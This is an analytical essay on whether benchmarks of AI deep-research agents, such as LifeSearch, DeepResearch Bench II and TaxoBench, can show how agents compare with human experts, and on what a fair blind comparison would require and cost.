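GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4 percent on LifeSearch. Experts wrote the criteria, but none wrote a report for the judge to mark, so the score doesn't show how the agent compares with experts. Even the reports that Wang and colleagues had people rank all came from agents. The agent would be about 37 points behind an expert who scored 100 percent on the same tasks, about 7 points behind one who scored 70, and ahead of one who scored 55.

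An expert would almost certainly score below 100 on LifeSearch, because its judge makes mistakes and experts leave things out or disagree with the rubric's author about what a request implies. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, concede that even an expert's report is unlikely to satisfy every reviewer on the first attempt. Consultants might also fall short of 100 percent on the consulting benchmark, where the best agent had 15.7 percent of its responses accepted but nobody graded a consultant's.

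### What a valid comparison needs

In a valid comparison, experts and agents write reports on the same request, and graders mark both with the same rubric without knowing who wrote which.

The agent and the expert must be given the same request because writers leave out whatever their readers don't need. An analyst who writes for fund managers won't explain what a profit margin is, so the report would lose marks on a rubric meant for beginners.

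Hiding the authors' names may not keep the grading blind. Sol's LifeSearch reports averaged nearly 24,000 characters, and few people would write that much about choosing a university. Testers could set a word limit and a common layout, then ask the graders to guess whether a person or an agent wrote each report. If they guess right much more than half the time, the grading was not really blind.

The expert who competes with the agents should not write the rubric. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert-level reports, shows one way to avoid this. Its 101 rubric items are based on 80 existing standards for reports in 20 fields and apply to all 50 tasks, so no single author's choices decide what counts as a good report. An expert also lists the content that each task requires, and in a comparison with people, that expert would have to be someone other than the competitor.

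Graders can also compare two reports directly. According to Asthana and colleagues, GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, relies mainly on blind pairwise comparisons and uses rubrics only as a supplement. A grader comparing two reports can give credit for a good point that no rubric writer thought of.

Testers need at least two experts per request. Otherwise they can't tell whether an agent differs from experts in general or only from the one they hired. They should also record how long each expert worked, what the work cost and whether the expert used AI.

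### Scoring a report against a reference

Some benchmarks compare each agent's report with a reference report. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, do this for 100 tasks, which they obtained from people with doctorates or senior practitioners with over five years' experience. For each task, an LLM judge writes criteria and weights under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. It then scores the agent's report and the reference side by side. If the agent's weighted score is $A$ and the reference's is $R$, the final score is

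$$S = \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

Du and colleagues chose this method because the judge tended to give uniformly high marks to reports it saw alone. A score of 0.5, which they report as 50, means that the judge rated the two reports equally. If the reference earns 8 out of 10 and the agent earns 6, the agent's score is $6/14$, or 43. The agent earned three quarters as many points as the reference, so 43 is not a failing grade. Mei and colleagues report a score of 43.0 for a version of their small agent.

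The table shows some of the original results as a share of the reference's score, calculated as $S/(1-S)$. The conversion is approximate because each score is an average over many tasks.

| System | Score | Share of the reference's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 73% |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 40.2 | 67% |
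| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 30.3 | 43% |

Du and colleagues took the reference reports from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, as it was in April 2025, not from the experts who wrote the tasks. A score of 50 therefore means parity with that commercial product. Gemini's own agent scored close to 50 because its reports were compared with earlier ones from the same product. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may give higher scores to reports in its own style.

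The reference stays fixed while agents improve. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which includes a test from September 2026, still lists the snapshot from April 2025. An agent that scores 55 today has beaten a product that is about 20 months old, but its score does not measure how it compares with experts.

Testers could replace each reference with an expert's report, and the same formula would then measure parity with that expert. They would still need to check the judge's scores against people's ratings, and people don't always agree. Du and colleagues had three experts rate four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese tasks, but dropped 13 tasks from part of their analysis because the experts' ratings were too inconsistent.

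### Criteria from an expert's article

Li and colleagues built DeepResearch Bench II from 132 openly licensed expert articles from journals, conferences and institutions. Most of the articles would have taken specialists weeks or months to produce. A language model turned each article into a research request and a list of pass/fail criteria. The benchmark has 9,430 criteria, or about 71 per task, in three groups: recall of information, analysis and presentation.

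The researchers then had a judge mark each article against its own criteria. If an article met fewer than 90 percent of the recall criteria or of the analysis criteria, the model had probably invented some of them, so it started again. Annotators removed redundant and illogical criteria, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the rest.

The table shows five of the eight agents that Li and colleagues tested in late 2025.

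| Agent | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 40.0% | 49.9% | 89.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.1% | 48.9% | 91.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 51.9% | 90.2% | 42.0% |
| Perplexity | 33.1% | 44.5% | 79.3% | 38.6% |
| Tongyi | 23.0% | 35.9% | 86.1% | 29.9% |

Scores have since risen. The highest score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, a leaderboard for a version with 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria, is 56.1 percent.

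Li and colleagues interpret their results as a substantial gap between agents and human experts. The agents missed more than half of what the articles contained. But the researchers rewrote the criteria until the articles passed, so the articles' near-perfect scores don't show how well experts would do. A fair test would score a different expert who answered the same request without seeing the article.

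That expert might do much worse than the article, because most research questions have more than one good answer. One criterion requires a report to attribute the loss of labour in small cities to a mismatch in the structure of jobs. An economist who blamed housing or wages, with good evidence, would fail it. Suppose a second expert wrote an equally good article that made 60 percent of the first one's points. It would score 60, and an agent that scored 45 would be 15 points behind the second expert instead of 55 behind the first.

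Li and colleagues made the criteria this specific so that a judge with no knowledge of the subject would not accept an invented reason. They also told their experts to keep only the information that a task needs. The objection is therefore weaker for a basic statistic that any competent report would include than for an explanation or a choice of examples. Even so, all eight agents did better on analysis than on recall, so disagreements over interpretation probably don't account for most of the lost marks. The agents may have missed important facts or chosen different facts from those in the article.

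The agents also had to work without the most useful source, the original article. They were told not to open it because it contains the answers. If an agent cited it anyway, Li and colleagues left out the criteria it had met that way. The test needs this restriction, but a person with the same question would start with an expert review if they found one.

Basing the criteria on several expert reports would make them depend less on one author. *RubricAtlas* (2026) identifies kinds of analysis that recur in experts' reports on different subjects of the same type, and checks whether an agent's report includes them. In reports on companies, for example, these might include a comparison with competitors. Researchers could build such a rubric from all but one of the expert reports and then score the one they left out, so that the method doesn't guarantee the expert's score. However, *RubricAtlas*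 measures how complete a report is, but not how sound its arguments are.

### Finding the papers that experts cited

Another way to use published work is to check whether agents find the sources it cites. For *TaxoBench*, first released in January 2026, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues chose 72 highly cited surveys of research on large language models. They gave each survey's topic to seven commercial agents and compared the papers the agents found with 3,815 papers cited in the surveys, about 53 per survey.

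| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% | 17.9% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

In a good run, the best agent found about 11 of the 53 papers for a typical survey, but its average recall over three runs was lower, at 17.8 percent. When Zhang and colleagues tested three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.1 percent. None had an F1 above 19.7 percent, so the precision of the agent with the highest recall was at most about 16 percent. It found more of the cited papers mainly by listing more.

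Part of the shortfall comes from how few papers the agents listed. o3's recall and precision imply that it returned roughly 38 papers per topic. Even if the survey's reference list had included all of them, o3's recall would have been only about 71 percent. A survey should be thorough, so a short list is a weakness, but a different one from being unable to find the papers.

A paper that a survey doesn't cite can still be a correct answer. The survey may cite only one of five papers that introduced similar methods, and an agent that lists another of the five gets no credit. Relevant papers published after the survey also lower the agent's precision, because the survey couldn't cite them and the scoring counts everything the agent returns. If the agent can return only 40 papers and half of them are newer than the survey, its recall falls too.

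Zhang and colleagues take the low precision to mean that most of what the agents found was peripheral. They could test this by asking specialists to judge the relevance of a mix of cited and uncited papers, without telling them which were cited. About 27 of o3's 38 papers were not on the experts' list. If specialists judged half of those relevant, o3's precision would rise from 29 to about 65 percent. Its recall would stay at 21 percent, which is harder to excuse because other researchers have relied on these surveys and presumably on the papers they discuss.

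This test has no human score for finding papers. Two groups of experts who surveyed the same topic would also produce different reference lists. If the second group cited 70 percent of the first group's papers, the agent's 21 percent would look very poor, but if it cited only 30 percent, the agent would be fairly close to the experts. Comparing existing surveys of one topic from around the same date would give a rough estimate of this overlap.

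### People and models sorting the same papers

*TaxoBench* does include people in its other half, which tests how well a model organises papers once it has them. Each survey contains a taxonomy, a tree of headings and subheadings with papers under the lowest ones. Zhang and colleagues gave models the titles and abstracts of the papers a survey cited and asked for a taxonomy. Two people with a background in the field, paid 100 yuan an hour, did the same for ten of the surveys without seeing the published taxonomies.

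The main score, Sem-Path, measures how closely the headings above each paper match those in the published tree in meaning. The adjusted Rand index measures how similarly two trees group the papers, regardless of headings. It is 100 percent for identical groups and about zero for random ones.

| Ten surveys | Sem-Path | Sem-Path, equal depth | Adjusted Rand index | Levels in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
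| First person | 55.2% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 4.6 |
| Second person | 52.6% | 52.6% | 23.0% | 4.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.3% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 3.1 |

These results show that measuring Sem-Path scores against 100 percent is misleading, because the two people averaged only 54 percent. Kimi K3 scored about 71 points below a perfect score but only about 25 points below the people. The effective bottom of the scale is about 27 percent, which is the score of a tree with no organisation at all. Much of the 25-point gap arises because the model built shallower trees. When Zhang and colleagues flattened the published trees to the model's depth, the people's lead shrank to about 13 points, though they still led on all ten surveys.

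The Rand index shows why one expert isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues would have reported that people beat the model by 29 points if they had hired only the first expert, and that the model beat people by 18 if they had hired only the second. The two experts agreed with each other less (22.9 percent) than the model agreed with the published surveys.

The people also may not have worked entirely from scratch. The paper prints one human taxonomy beside the published one, for a survey of language-model agents. Both sort all 33 papers into the same seven groups, with slightly different headings, such as "Tool Development" for "Tool Creation" and "Tool Utilization" for "Tool Employment". Both even put a survey of knowledge graphs by itself under long-term memory. Zhang and colleagues told the participants not to look up the surveys and to report any they remembered. But these are well-known surveys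 in the participants' own field, and someone who half remembered the original could have reproduced it without meaning to. If this happened often, some of the people's lead over the agents comes from knowing the answer. One example can't show how often it happened, and the second person's low Rand score suggests that it wasn't common.

### The closest study of full reports

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared experts' and agents' reports on the same research request, with blind grading under one rubric and a record of the time and cost of each report. The timed trials on search tasks are similar in some respects, but their participants looked up facts and filled in tables rather than writing reports.

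*Deep FinResearch Bench*, the closest study for full reports, compares agents with investment analysts. For each professional report, the researchers had agents write one on the same company and quarter, with a closely matching publication date. The date matters because an agent writing a few weeks later might already have the company's results.

The researchers tried two ways of instructing the agents. In one, the agent received the task, the company and the period, and had to find a standard template for such reports. In the other, OpenAI's o3 first analyzed each firm's reports to work out what they normally contain, and the agents received this as guidance. Early tests suggested that the guided reports were more comprehensive, so the researchers chose this method.

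This avoids penalising agents for not knowing a firm's house style, but it also gives them an outline based on experts' work. The analysts wrote for their firms' clients without knowing the benchmark's criteria, and they may have had paid data or contact with company managers. If either side scores higher, the reason could therefore be these differences as well as the quality of the research. However, investment reports contain forecasts, which can be compared with a company's later results to see whose was closer, without a rubric.

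### What the missing study would cost

Researchers already regularly have people compare agents' reports blind. For *QUEST* (2026), four annotators ranked reports from four agents on 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, without knowing which agent had written which. OpenAI's agent had the best average rank, 1.83, followed by Gemini's with 2.09, QUEST's own with 2.29 and Tongyi's with 3.79. *CompareDR* (2026) collected 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks and had people choose the better report in 80 pairs, with ties allowed. Either study could have included an expert's report as another anonymous entry.

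The main cost would be the experts' time. Suppose that graders prefer the experts' reports 60 percent of the time, with no ties. To show that this isn't chance, the margin of error has to be below 10 points, which takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92$$

requests, or 93 to be safe. At eight hours per report, one expert for each request would need about 740 hours, and two would need about 1,500. That is a lot, but Wang and colleagues' team spent more than 4,500 hours writing the tasks and criteria for LifeSearch.

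The choice of eight hours affects the result. An agent may finish in ten minutes, while the articles behind DeepResearch Bench II took weeks or months. Testers could ask each expert for a draft after one hour and a finished report after eight, and have graders compare both with the agent's report. The agent's report might well be better than the draft but worse than the finished report, and a client could then decide whether the difference was worth another seven hours of an expert's time.
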